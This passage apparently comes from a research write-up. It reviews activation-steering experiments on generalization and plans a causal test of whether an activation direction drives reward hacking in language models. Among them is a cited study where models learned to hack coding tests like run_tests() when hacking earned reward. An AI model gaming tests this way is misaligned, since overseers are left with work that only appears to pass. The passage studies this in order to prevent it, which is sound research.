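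Yang and Park did something similar for generalization. They took models that had generalized poorly and trained them on ordinary pretraining text while pulling their activations towards those of a model that generalized well, and they kept pulling during fine-tuning. Two such models reached accuracies of 0.28 and 0.27 on the test. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead made their predictions more like its own, but accuracy stayed at about 0.07. Pulling a model towards its own earlier activations didn't help either, so the benefit depended on using the good model's activations.

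They then used each of 274 models as the source for the same recipient. The recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with how well the source generalized when it was fine-tuned under a similar constraint. This is much better evidence that the activations matter than the probe's 7 hits out of 15. They also improved generalization in two small language models from the Pythia family, but only by copying activations from deep layers. An intervention at the wrong layer could therefore produce a misleading null result.

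In the main experiment, the change before fine-tuning led to the improvement only when the pull was kept up afterwards. Reinforcement learning might undo an edit in the same way, so researchers should track the reading during the run. Holding the reading in place with a penalty also changes the training recipe, and a penalty on activations could slow learning of any kind, so they would need a comparison group with an equally strong penalty that holds the model to its original activations.

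Changing a model's general character before training alters many things at once, so it can't test a particular direction. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, models that had first learned to follow a written constitution still learned to hack coding tasks when hacking earned reward. On text tasks unlike those in training, they hacked about half as often as the model without this preparation. This result suggests measuring hacking outside the training environment as well, because an edit that doesn't change `run_tests()` hacking might still affect how far hacking spreads.

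An intervention on one checkpoint needs more seeds than the correlational experiment. If the edit shifts the onset of hacking by one between-seed standard deviation, detecting the shift takes about 16 runs with the edit and 16 without, or around 1,600 GPU-hours. The random-direction group adds 800. If hacking takes over sooner with a positive $\alpha$, later with a negative one, and at the usual time with a random direction, the measured direction very likely contributes to learning to hack in that model. If the timing doesn't change, the reading could still be a useful warning, but developers would have no reason to expect that suppressing the direction before training would prevent hacking.
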